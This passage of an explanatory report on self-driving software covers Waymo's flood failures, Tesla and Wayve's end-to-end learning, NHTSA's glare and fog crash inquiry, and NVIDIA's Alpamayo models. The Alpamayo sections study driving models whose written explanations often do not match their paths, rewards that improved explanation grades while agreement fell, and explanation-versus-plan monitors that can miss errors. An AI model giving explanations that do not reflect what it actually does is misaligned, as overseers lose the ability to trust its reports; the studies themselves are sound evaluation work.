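A month later, on 20 May, a sudden storm hit Atlanta and another empty Waymo got stuck despite these controls. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports Waymo's explanation that this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory, and before Waymo's other triggers could take effect.

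A Waymo carrying Rachel Knudsen in Atlanta that day got stuck in water three times. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that the second time, it entered a flooded road at normal speed and stood there for five to ten minutes before pulling itself out. The third time, under a bridge, traffic was getting through in the left lane, but the car took the right one, where the water was deeper, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out. This is one passenger's account, but it suggests that the car was not using the obvious clue of which lane other drivers were getting through. By that Friday, Waymo had stopped service in Atlanta and four Texas cities, according to The Washington Times (2026).

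In San Francisco in November, the cars made the opposite mistake. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the only passable lanes. A passenger elsewhere in the city said his car had pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half. *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (The Machine Record, 2026) reports that Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, but the company did not pause the service until about 11 a.m., about 40 minutes after the blockage on Oak Street.

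It is unclear whether Waymo had installed a final fix by then, so the contrast with April may come from new software or just from slower streets. Either way, the trade-off is difficult. Let p be the chance that the water is too deep, C the cost of driving into deep water and S the cost of stopping needlessly. Stopping is the better choice when

p·C > (1 − p)·S

If driving into deep water is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever p is above about 0.1%. On a day when half the streets have puddles, it will stop constantly. Stopping is also worse when the car blocks the best lane or when dozens of cars stop at once, and a car that treats S as fixed won't account for this.

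Five days later, Waymo avoided the problem by pausing its Bay Area service before another set of storms and unusually high tides, as ABC News reported in *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). City officials were asking people to avoid unnecessary travel, so the pause hardly showed a weakness specific to robotaxis.

### Coping with a condition, noticing it and having approval for it

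Software can handle a new condition without detecting that it is new. The Waabi Driver may have done this in its first rain, if the sensor readings were similar enough to familiar ones. This becomes a problem in heavier rain, because if the software has detected nothing unusual, nothing prompts it to slow down or request help before its performance falls. Waymo's car in April, by contrast, detected the water but drove into it anyway.

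Engineers have several ways to detect unfamiliar conditions. The simplest is to monitor the sensors, for instance by checking how many lidar pulses come back and from how far away. Another is to train several copies of a network from different random starting points and compare their outputs. Five copies might output speeds between 64 and 66 mph on a dry highway but between 30 and 66 mph in thick spray, and the wider spread is a reason for caution. But copies trained on the same recordings can make the same errors. If those recordings contain no floods, all five may mistake smooth grey water for tarmac and output 65 mph.

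False alarms are a further difficulty. A detector might catch 99% of unfamiliar minutes of driving and wrongly flag 1% of ordinary ones. If one minute in 10,000 is unfamiliar, only about one alarm in 100 is real. A vehicle that pulled over for each alarm would stop needlessly every couple of hours. Slowing down is less disruptive, and engineers can reserve stopping for alarms that last or that several sensors confirm. US regulators are looking into a related problem at Tesla, whose software may not respond properly when glare or fog reduces what its cameras can see.

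People decide which conditions a vehicle is approved to drive in, and they can be too permissive or too cautious. Waymo's cars were approved to operate in conditions they could not handle in Atlanta, while Aurora may have kept trucks parked in Texas in rain they could have handled. If approval depends on the weather, a person or system also has to check the weather continually. Waymo relied partly on official alerts, which came too late in Atlanta. A check on the vehicle itself would react sooner, but it has to work in the same conditions that degrade the sensors.

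This matters for trucks even after they are approved to drive in rain. Light rain can become a downpour within minutes, and a truck between Dallas and Houston may be miles from the next exit. It can slow down, continue to somewhere safe or stop on the shoulder, where other drivers may not see it in time. Aurora's February and May letters do not specify how much rainfall requires a truck to stop or what the truck does if a storm hits between exits.

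## Tesla and Wayve on the case for end-to-end learning, and its test in poor visibility

Tesla and Wayve both rely on end-to-end learning. Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. Tesla also runs a robotaxi service on the same kind of neural network. Wayve, a London company that Alex Kendall co-founded in 2017, develops driving software for other companies' cars.

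Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, told computer-vision researchers in the talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) that Tesla used to build modular software because it was much easier to debug. The company gave up this approach mainly because engineers could not write down what people want from a driver, and because too much information was lost between perception and planning.

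### Driving values that are hard to write as rules

A car that brakes very early for an obstacle, for example, wastes time, and one that brakes very late is unpleasant to ride in. The best moment depends on the speed and the situation, so no single number covers every case.

Elluswamy also shows a Tesla moving into the oncoming lane to get round a puddle. A planner that adds a penalty of 50 for entering that lane and 5 for driving through a puddle will never go round. If engineers cut the first penalty to 3, it will go round even just before a blind bend. So they have to make the lane penalty depend on how much of the road is visible and whether anyone is coming, and the puddle penalty depend on the puddle's depth and who might get splashed. A person judges all this at a glance. In a post quoted by Teslarati, Elluswamy calls such choices "mini-trolley problems" and argues that a network trained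 on human driving picks up human values.

This is a good argument against hand-written costs, but avoiding them doesn't require end-to-end learning. Aurora's planner learns its reward from expert drivers, and QuAD learns its cost weights similarly, yet both plan from readable predictions. Urmson's objection also applies, since a system that learns from people copies their faults, such as rolling stops.

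### Information lost between perception and planning

Only the argument about interfaces really supports training perception and planning together. In one of Elluswamy's clips, a Tesla waits for the last of several chickens to cross the road. In another, geese stand in the car's way and don't move, so it reverses and drives round them.

Suppose a modular system describes each object by its class, position and speed. A goose about to cross and a goose that has settled down may then produce the same message: animal, 12 metres ahead, speed zero. If x is the camera data, g is the perception stage and π is the planner, the car's action is

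a = π(g(x))

If g(x₁) = g(x₂), the planner takes the same action in both scenes, however good it is. Suppose the bird is about to cross in 50 of 100 such encounters. A planner that always waits is wrong 50 times, and so is one that always drives round. A network that can use the bird's posture, and judges it correctly nine times out of ten, is wrong 10 times.

Engineers could add a field for "likely to cross" and get the same improvement, but someone has to think of each new field. A list of objects may have no place for a puddle. The interface between perception and planning can also discard uncertainty. If perception gives a 60% chance that a shape in the lane is a plastic bag and a 40% chance that it is a rock, but passes on only "bag", the planner drives over it.

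With end-to-end training, developers don't have to choose the fields in advance, but the training works only if the recordings contain enough geese, or something like them. Modular developers can also recover much of the lost information by passing learned vectors between stages, though this makes the system somewhat less transparent.

Elluswamy also argues that a single network's timing is more predictable, because it does much the same calculation every time, while software with many branches can take longer in some scenes than in others. At 65 mph, a car travels almost three metres during an unexpected delay of a tenth of a second.

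### Learning from a fleet

Tesla also has far more driving to learn from than any developer with a test fleet. In a public post quoted in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), Tesla said its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. That is about 206 million miles a day. At that rate, something that happens once every 100 million miles would happen somewhere in the fleet about twice a day.

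Most of this driving is uneventful, and Tesla could not store all of it. Elluswamy describes several ways of selecting the useful parts. A car can save a clip when a fixed trigger fires, when a small network recognises a particular kind of scene, or when the driving model's prediction differs from what happened. In his best example of the result, a car ahead spins out on a highway. The Tesla starts braking at roughly 4 metres per second squared before the other car hits the barrier and bounces back towards the Tesla's lane. The clip is impressive, but Tesla chose it, and a single clip cannot show how often the software misses such events.

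In the same post, Tesla concludes from the mileage that FSD can "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". This does not follow, because the system can learn from an event only if the car saves it, and the recording may show a person handling it badly. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether the statement is accurate.

### Tesla's network and its learned simulator

Nebot and Berrio Perez date Tesla's first true end-to-end system to version 12 of FSD, released in 2024, in which one network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code. The network's main input is video from seven or eight five-megapixel cameras. It also receives the route, the car's speed and other data on the car's motion, but uses no lidar or radar. Later versions also use sound from outside the car.

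Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of this input amounts to about two billion tokens, the small pieces of data a network processes. The output is about two tokens, for the next steering and acceleration. Because the input is so much larger than the output, a network can easily learn an accidental pattern. If most recordings of a certain bridge come from rush hour, it might learn to slow down for the bridge itself. Tesla relies on carefully selected training data to prevent this.

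Elluswamy considers evaluation the hardest part of the work. A network can do extremely well in open-loop tests and still drive badly. Tesla has therefore trained a second network to act as a simulator. It estimates

p(sₜ₊₁ | s₁, …, sₜ, aₜ)

where s is what the cameras record at each moment and aₜ is the car's action. The simulator generates the next images for all eight cameras, the driving network chooses an action from them, and the two continue in turn. The training data is cheap because even bad driving shows what follows from an action.

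Engineers can use the simulator to test new software on old failures. In one clip, a Tesla had passed rather close to a pedestrian. In the simulated replay with newer software, the car moved over much earlier. Engineers can also alter a recorded scene so that another car cuts across the Tesla's path, or train the driving network in the simulator by reinforcement learning. Elluswamy showed six minutes of continuous generated video, but gave no figure for how closely driving in the simulator matches driving on the road.

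### Readable outputs and the black-box charge

Tesla's network is partly open to inspection. Engineers can prompt it for a three-dimensional map of occupied space, or the objects, traffic lights, signs and road boundaries in a scene. It can also produce a model of the scene that they can rotate on a screen, and answers in words to questions about why it did something.

However, Elluswamy says that only the control actions matter in the car and that "everything else is auxiliary". Unlike QuAD's planner, the network can steer using information about traffic that never appears in the readable outputs. He thinks the readable outputs give "some guarantees" about safety. That claim seems too strong unless another component acts on those outputs, and he describes none.

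They are still useful for debugging. If the obstacle is missing from the occupancy map in most clips where the car braked late, engineers probably have a perception problem. If the map was right, they cannot use it to find out why the car braked late. An explanation in words has the same weakness if the network generates it after acting. Elluswamy says the model can also reason in words before it acts, as NVIDIA's Alpamayo does, but only where the extra delay is acceptable.

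In a post quoted in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, he fairly concedes that modular systems "may be easier to develop and debug in the beginning". Of the three kinds of verification, Tesla's design allows some inspection but, as far as outsiders can tell, no proof about how the car drives. Tesla therefore has to rely mostly on testing, which makes the quality of its road record very important.

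### Wayve's plans with carmakers

Wayve makes a similar case without Tesla's commitment to cameras. Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026) reports that Wayve's software works with many kinds of sensor and chip, so almost any carmaker could license it. Kendall says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that Wayve trains one large network and adapts it to each application because a separate network for each would overload the company.

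Wayve says it has tested the system in hundreds of cities without first mapping the roads or writing code for local quirks. This is decent evidence that the software can start driving in a new place, but we can't tell how well it drove there without knowing how often human drivers took over.

Wayve's network produces what the company calls a safety map of the surrounding traffic and uses it to identify safe paths. Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI, argues that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations nobody foresaw, while people stay safe by becoming more cautious. Caution is a sensible goal for a network, but if the same network produces both the safety map and the driving, both can miss the same cyclist. Waymo, which also uses end-to-end learning, told Reuters that such models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale" and also keeps conventional rules.

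Nissan plans to use Wayve's system in its Elgrand people-mover in Japan during the year ending March 2028. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, calls the system the "most advanced" but finds it "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". His complaint carries more weight than a rival's would, because Nissan wants the product to work. Wayve also plans to supply robotaxis made by Stellantis for Uber's network. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, expects end-to-end systems to be quicker to develop and deploy, but would not call either approach safer.

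### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA began investigating how FSD performs in poor visibility. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), four Teslas had crashed after driving into conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

One of those crashes killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. According to the state police account reported by KQED, shortly after 5 p.m. two vehicles had collided on Interstate 17 and blocked the left lane, and a Toyota had stopped at the scene. A Tesla Model Y then struck the pedestrian.

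In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. By then the case covered nine crashes and about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA (2026) lists six more incidents that might be related.

The agency is examining what it calls the degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, it failed to detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's records showed further similar crashes, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

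A late alert does little to help a driver at highway speed. A driver who takes two seconds to respond at 65 mph travels 58 metres before braking, then needs about 60 more to stop, decelerating at 7 metres per second squared. To stop in time, the driver needs the alert about four seconds before the car would reach the obstacle.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash. Tesla concluded from its analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA is concerned about the updated version too. In March it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It also thinks Tesla may have under-reported crashes, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying them consistently.

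In July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. Among other things, it asked why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, how often the detector raises false alarms and misses real problems, and whether statements such as Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" are accurate. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the requests. No recall appears to have followed so far. Tesla has settled a lawsuit over the Arizona death and says it has changed the cameras on older vehicles, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*.

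### Separating the cameras from the network

Most of what NHTSA has found so far concerns choices other than end-to-end learning, so these crashes do not by themselves show that end-to-end learning is at fault.

Glare can destroy information before any software receives it. If a camera sensor's maximum reading is 4,095, it might normally read 300 for a patch of road and 100 for a dark car. If glare adds 4,000 to both, the sensor returns 4,095 for each, and the car can't be distinguished from the road. A modular system using the same camera would lose the car too. The glare would not affect radar, which Tesla began dropping in 2021. Wayve's software shows that an end-to-end network can also take radar data, so choosing end-to-end learning doesn't require dropping radar.

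One of the documents Tesla gave NHTSA is titled "Radar Saves Us", and NHTSA thinks it bears on Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. The document is not public. NHTSA also notes that Tesla told investors in April 2025 that a technique called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare. The name suggests that the software works from the sensor's raw readings. That would help if ordinary image processing had washed out the car, but not if the sensor itself had reached its limit.

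The missing warnings are a separate fault. A large patch of the image where every pixel is at its maximum value is easy to recognise, so a camera-only car could at least alert its driver. Fog and dust are harder to recognise because they dim the picture gradually.

End-to-end learning might add another problem, because the driver in a training recording may see well through glare that washes out the camera's image. If most recordings with washed-out images show drivers continuing at 65 mph because they could see the road was clear, the network may learn to continue at 65 mph whenever the image washes out. This weakness of imitation is plausible, but nobody has shown that it caused any of the nine crashes.

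It is unclear which crashes involved an end-to-end system. The Arizona crash happened in 2023, before the release year Nebot and Berrio Perez give for version 12, so the car was probably running older software with hand-written planning code. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the software version in every case. Until the answers are public, the crashes are weak evidence about end-to-end learning, though they are fairly strong evidence against relying on cameras without a dependable warning.

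### Supervised miles and driverless miles

A crash under supervision usually requires two failures: the software makes a dangerous mistake, and the driver doesn't correct it in time. If e is the rate of such mistakes and h is the share that drivers catch, then

crashes per mile = e·(1 − h)

This means that very different systems can have the same supervised record:

| Dangerous mistakes by the software | Share the driver catches | Crash rate with a driver | Crash rate without one |
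|---|---|---|---|
| One per 10,000 miles | 99% | One per million miles | One per 10,000 miles |
| One per 100,000 miles | 90% | One per million miles | One per 100,000 miles |
| One per million miles | 0% | One per million miles | One per million miles |

Crash counts alone cannot distinguish these systems, no matter how many supervised miles they drive. Developers also need to know how often drivers took over and what would have happened if they had not, which usually requires simulating the rest of the scene.

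The share of mistakes that drivers catch also changes as the software improves. Suppose the software goes from one mistake per 10,000 miles to one per 100,000, and drivers, now more relaxed, catch 95% of them instead of 99%. The crash rate only halves, even though the software makes a tenth as many mistakes. In glare, a driver who gets no alert may catch even fewer.

The roads also differ. Owners use FSD on all sorts of roads and can switch it off when conditions look difficult, while a robotaxi works in an area its operator has chosen. Supervised miles help engineers find mistakes and collect training data, but only driverless miles directly measure how often the car crashes without someone ready to take the wheel.

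### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the passenger seat and remote staff who could watch the cars and intervene. By July 2026 it reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The claim of zero notable incidents depends on what counts as notable. Even with no incidents at all, that distance would rule out only an incident rate higher than about one every 127,000 miles.

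James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reports that Tesla's unsupervised total had passed one million miles by 3 September. On 2 December, Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that Tesla did not make clear whether this includes supervised driving. It probably does, because driving another nine million miles in 90 days would take 500 cars each covering 200 miles a day. In late September, Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles*, put the number active in Austin over the previous week at eight. Tesla operates in other cities and may have expanded quickly, but eight cars is far short of 500. Waymo has driven more than 200 million autonomous miles.

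Tesla now also uses the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals. In early December it carried passengers only in Austin and Dallas, with Miami due to follow on the 10th. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight crashes in the two months after the car's launch. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less, and the two that caused injuries happened in high-speed trials with a test driver. Without the Cybercab's mileage, nobody can calculate a crash rate. Comparing the car with human drivers is also hard, because people often don't report a bump at 5 mph.

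The record of Tesla's supervised cars is much larger and also hard to interpret. The newsletter Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counts 950 crashes between January and September 2026 in which driver assistance was in use and airbags deployed, about 2.7 times as many as in the same months of 2025. Part of the increase reflects more driving, but Motorhead, a harsh critic of Tesla, finds that crashes rose faster than miles driven.

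City streets made up 42% of FSD miles in Tesla's October report, compared with 36% a year earlier, and crashes are usually more frequent there. If the crash rate were 0.5 per million miles in cities and 0.2 on highways, that shift would raise the overall rate by only about 6%, so it is unlikely to explain a large deterioration. Supporting the newsletter's headline claim that FSD has become less safe than human drivers would also require a human crash rate for the same roads, kinds of car and severity of crash. Tesla's claim of nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers requires the same comparison.

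Motorhead also notes that the latest crash reports include five interventions by remote operators. So even "unsupervised" miles can involve a person, and outsiders can't judge how well the cars drive by themselves until Tesla publishes how often operators intervene.

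## NVIDIA Alpamayo, a driving model that writes out its reasons

Alpamayo is a family of driving models from the chipmaker NVIDIA that write out a reason for the car's next move before producing its path. Engineers call them vision-language-action models because one system takes in camera images, writes text and outputs driving. Wayve tried the idea earlier with LINGO-1, a 2023 model that commented on driving, and LINGO-2, which produced both the words and the driving a year later. When it launched the Alpamayo family in 2026, NVIDIA called explainability "critical to scaling trust and safety". The written reasons can serve that purpose only if the car acts on them.

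### From camera frames to a path

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the original model. Suppose a truck has stopped ahead and blocks the left side of the lane. The model first turns each camera image into tokens. A 448-by-280-pixel image becomes 160 tokens, in effect one for each 28-by-28-pixel square. A language model called Cosmos-Reason processes these tokens together with the car's recent motion and writes a short explanation, such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck".

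A smaller network, the decoder, then produces an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second over about six seconds. Equations of motion turn these into positions. The decoder begins with random values and corrects them in a few steps, a method called flow matching. Each step is

a ← a + δ·v(a, o, r)

where a is the list of controls, o is the camera and motion data, r is the written reason, δ is the step size and v is the correction that the network has learned. In training, engineers mix a human driver's controls with random noise, and the network learns to output the difference between the two. If the human braked at −3 metres per second squared and the noise is +1, the correct output is −4. With five steps, δ is 0.2, so each step changes the value by −0.8 and together they take it from +1 to −3.

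The decoder receives o as well as the reason, so it can get information about the truck from the camera data even if the reason never mentions it. The design therefore doesn't force the path to depend on the reason. QuAD's planner, by contrast, gets all its information about traffic from readable occupancy predictions.

### How NVIDIA labelled the explanations

NVIDIA trained the model on 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries and attached explanations to 700,000 video segments. Explanations in earlier datasets often gave vague advice to be careful or, because the annotator had watched the whole clip, cited events that hadn't happened yet.

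NVIDIA's annotators start from a keyframe, typically half a second before the car changes what it is doing. They watch only the two seconds before it and note anything that might matter, such as the stopped truck. Then they watch the next six seconds and pick the driver's decision from a fixed list of seven for speed and eight for steering. Finally, they write an explanation that links the decision to the causes they noted. People labelled or checked roughly a tenth of the data, and models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 labelled the rest in much the same way. GPT-5 also graded a sample of 2,000 labels, and its grades matched those of human evaluators 92% of the time.

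This keeps future events out of the explanations, but it can't reveal the driver's actual reason. If the driver moved right to avoid a pothole that the cameras barely show, the label will probably give the truck as the reason. The model therefore learns to write plausible explanations of human driving, which is a different skill from reporting what determined its own path.

KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) points out that NVIDIA released the weights of Alpamayo 1 but neither the 80,000 hours of data nor the training recipe. Outsiders can therefore test the model but not reproduce its training. The paper also introduces a far smaller open model that outscored the first two Alpamayo versions in simulation.

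### Rewarding agreement between words and path

After training by imitation learning alone, the model's explanations often didn't match its paths. In one example, the explanation described the car stopping at a stop sign and then accelerating, but the path stopped halfway and never resumed.

NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to correct this. A large language model grades each explanation from 0 to 5 against the reference label. Software also checks whether the path agrees with the explanation. It converts the path into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer right" and compares them with the decision in the text. The reward is 1 if they match in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. A further reward penalises collisions, jerky motion and distance from the human driver's path.

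The model makes several attempts at each scene, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If all six attempts give the explanation "nudge right" but only four of the paths go right, the average agreement reward is 0.67. The four matching attempts score 0.33 above the average and become more likely, while the other two score 0.67 below it and become less likely.

*Alpamayo-R1* reports these results for a small version of the model with half a billion parameters:

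| Training | Average path error | Explanation grade | Agreement of words and path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With explanation reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With explanation and agreement rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With explanation, agreement and safety rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

In the second row, NVIDIA rewarded only good explanations, and the explanations improved a lot while the paths matched them less often. A developer who looked only at the text would have thought the model was getting better. The agreement reward fixed the mismatch, but the agreement score seems to use the same matching rules as the reward, so training improved what the test measures. Most of the fall in close encounters came from the safety reward, which doesn't involve the explanation.

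### Planning, near misses and delay

To test whether explanations improve driving, NVIDIA trained otherwise similar models on the same clips with and without them. Each model proposed six paths, and NVIDIA scored only the one closest to the human driver's. With explanations, the error over six seconds fell from 0.834 to 0.794 metres in ordinary scenes and from 0.994 to 0.868 metres in difficult ones. Scoring only the best of six paths understates the error, since a car can follow only one, but both models were scored the same way.

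NVIDIA also ran closed-loop tests in AlpaSim, its open-source simulator, on 75 difficult scenarios of 20 seconds each. The car left the drivable area in 17% of scenarios without explanations and 11% with them. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, which the paper presents as a 25% reduction. One percentage point of 75 scenarios is less than one scenario, and the paper gives error margins of two to three points, so this is no real evidence of fewer close encounters. The other road users also followed recorded paths, so they could not react to the car.

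Writing a 40-token explanation increased the time for the whole calculation from 29 to 99 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card. A car at 65 mph travels two metres in the extra 70 milliseconds. NVIDIA also drove a test car through city streets without a human taking over, but the paper gives no mileage.

Later versions include both larger and smaller models. Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters, and NVIDIA offers it mainly for developers, who can use it to train compact models for the car. NVIDIA reports an AlpaSim score of 1.50 for it and 1.37 for Alpamayo 1.5, each with an uncertainty of 0.1 or slightly more. In the 2025 paper, this score was the average number of kilometres between incidents. On NVIDIA's own benchmark for driving explanations, Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433 and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502.

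Alpamayo 2 Edge has a two-billion-parameter language model and is small enough to run in a car. According to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), it takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to run on the company's in-car computer, during which a car at 65 mph travels about five metres. It saves time by writing an explanation only when one is needed. But if the model fails to detect a pedestrian, it may treat the scene as routine and write nothing, leaving investigators without an explanation for any resulting crash.

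### Whether the written reason causes the action

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. NVIDIA's planning results are evidence only of functional reasoning. Training on explanations could make a network better at detecting stopped trucks even if its decoder didn't use the text.

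High agreement doesn't show that the explanation is faithful either, because the words and the path could both come from the same camera features. A better test is to change the explanation while keeping the camera images the same, and see whether the path changes, similar to editing the occupancy in QuAD. If someone replaces "keep lane" with "turn right", a faithful model should turn right.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran this test on four models, including two versions of Alpamayo. A path might shift slightly after any change of wording, so they subtracted the shift that a harmless paraphrase caused:

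effect = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

D is the average distance between two paths. The table gives the effects in metres for three of the models on the same 349 driving events. For comparison, the last row gives the shift when the researchers blanked the cameras.

| Change | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 | AutoVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the explanation | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
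| Replace it with meaningless tokens | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Negate the decision | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Rewrite it as a different decision | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Blank the cameras | 3.24 | 3.28 | 2.58 |

AutoVLA, a model from outside NVIDIA, needs some text to drive normally, but the meaning of that text matters much less. Alpamayo-1.5 drives almost the same without an explanation, but a false one moves its path by around half a metre on average and the end of the path by up to 2.1 metres. Manalu and colleagues write that the released Alpamayo-R1 learned only by imitation, while version 1.5 also had reinforcement learning. The difference between the two suggests that NVIDIA's rewards made the path more responsive to what the explanation means.

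Even so, the largest effect in Alpamayo-1.5 is only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras, and Manalu and colleagues conclude that the coupling is weak. Blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, though, and a weak response to false text can be good. If the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should brake even when the explanation wrongly describes the road as clear. But if the car can safely act against its explanation, the explanation can't be trusted to account for what the car did.

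They also checked whether unedited explanations matched the paths. When Alpamayo-1.5's explanation described a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 cases, no better than a coin toss. AutoVLA's path matched in 66 of 74. This comparison may be unfair to Alpamayo, whose explanations often describe small nudges within a lane. On a gentle left bend with a radius of one kilometre, the road shifts five metres sideways over 100 metres, far more than any nudge, so a car could nudge right as stated and still end up on the left. AutoVLA's explanations usually matched its paths even though changing the text barely changed the path, which shows that a test of agreement cannot detect when the text has little effect on the driving.

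### Removing the object or adding a hazard

Manalu and colleagues also erased the object that an explanation cited, such as the stopped truck, from the camera images and ran the models again. The new explanations no longer cited the missing object. This is encouraging because it shows that the text responds to what the cameras record. However, the path did not always change when the explanation did. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's explanation changed from nudging right for a truck to nudging left for another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same. The study gives no count of how often this happened.

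Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, gave Alpamayo-1.5 explanations that called for incompatible manoeuvres, and its path did not change. They tested this in only one scene, so the result shows that the path can fail to follow the explanation, but not how often this happens. They also asked 13 models what would change if, say, a light turned red or a parked car were absent. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 37% correctly, below the 46% expected from guessing, while the general-purpose model Cosmos-Reason-2 got 71%. Part of the gap may come from formatting, because answers the software could not parse counted as wrong.

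To test how the models handle danger, Foutter and colleagues, who include an NVIDIA researcher, used an image generator to insert hazards such as fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 recorded scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's explanation was appropriate to the hazard in 17% of cases and its path in 15%, but both were appropriate in under 5%. In one scene, it wrote that it would yield to a cyclist and then steered without slowing down.

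Foutter and colleagues also trained their own model with a reward for consistency at each step, from the scene description to the path. Its words and path responded together in 7.6% of the scenes. They call this a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo, but the difference is small, with about five scenes for their model and three for Alpamayo. Another AI model judged the responses. None of the driving models had trained on generated images, so the low scores may partly reflect the artificial pictures.

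According to Manalu and colleagues, an earlier study by Song and colleagues in 2025 found that models could still plan well without generating any reasoning. That fits the later results, although the study compared separately trained models and did not change the explanation inside a single model.

### The conventional software in production cars

NVIDIA does not rely on the learned model alone in the cars it supplies. The Mercedes-Benz CLA's driver-assistance system, which is built on NVIDIA's software and leaves the driver responsible, runs an end-to-end model beside conventional driving software with hand-written rules. A separate component evaluates whether the learned model can handle the situation safely, and if its confidence is too low, the conventional software drives instead. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described this arrangement in his keynote at the CES trade show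 in January 2026. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo family of open AI models for autonomous vehicles* reports that in the same speech he called Alpamayo "the first thinking, reasoning open AI".

With the second system in place, the car's protection against a bad plan doesn't depend on the explanations being faithful. This doesn't prove that NVIDIA distrusts them, since safety engineers routinely duplicate critical systems. NVIDIA gives the explanations a smaller safety role, using them in validation work for Halos, its wider safety system, to let engineers examine how the model interpreted a scene. Even an unfaithful explanation can help with that, just as Tesla's occupancy maps help with debugging although they don't control the car.

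A car could also compare its explanations with its planned path while driving, and switch to the conventional software whenever they disagree. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies this kind of monitoring. The two are hard to compare because an explanation refers to things in the scene, such as a cyclist to yield to, while the path is only a list of coordinates. With the 0.83 agreement in NVIDIA's paper and ten plans a second, a simple monitor would raise nearly two alarms every second, many of them probably false alarms caused by its failure to interpret the text. It would also miss some of the worst errors. If the model never detects the cyclist, it may write that the road is clear and keep its speed, and the monitor will raise no alarm because the explanation matches the path.

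## Waymo and Mobileye on checking a learned driver with a separate safety layer

Waymo uses a safety layer in each car to check the model's plan, rather than comparing the plan with the model's own explanation. Waymo does not publish the rules this layer enforces. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, published rules for the same purpose in 2017, with formulas and proofs.

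### Waymo's fewer, larger models

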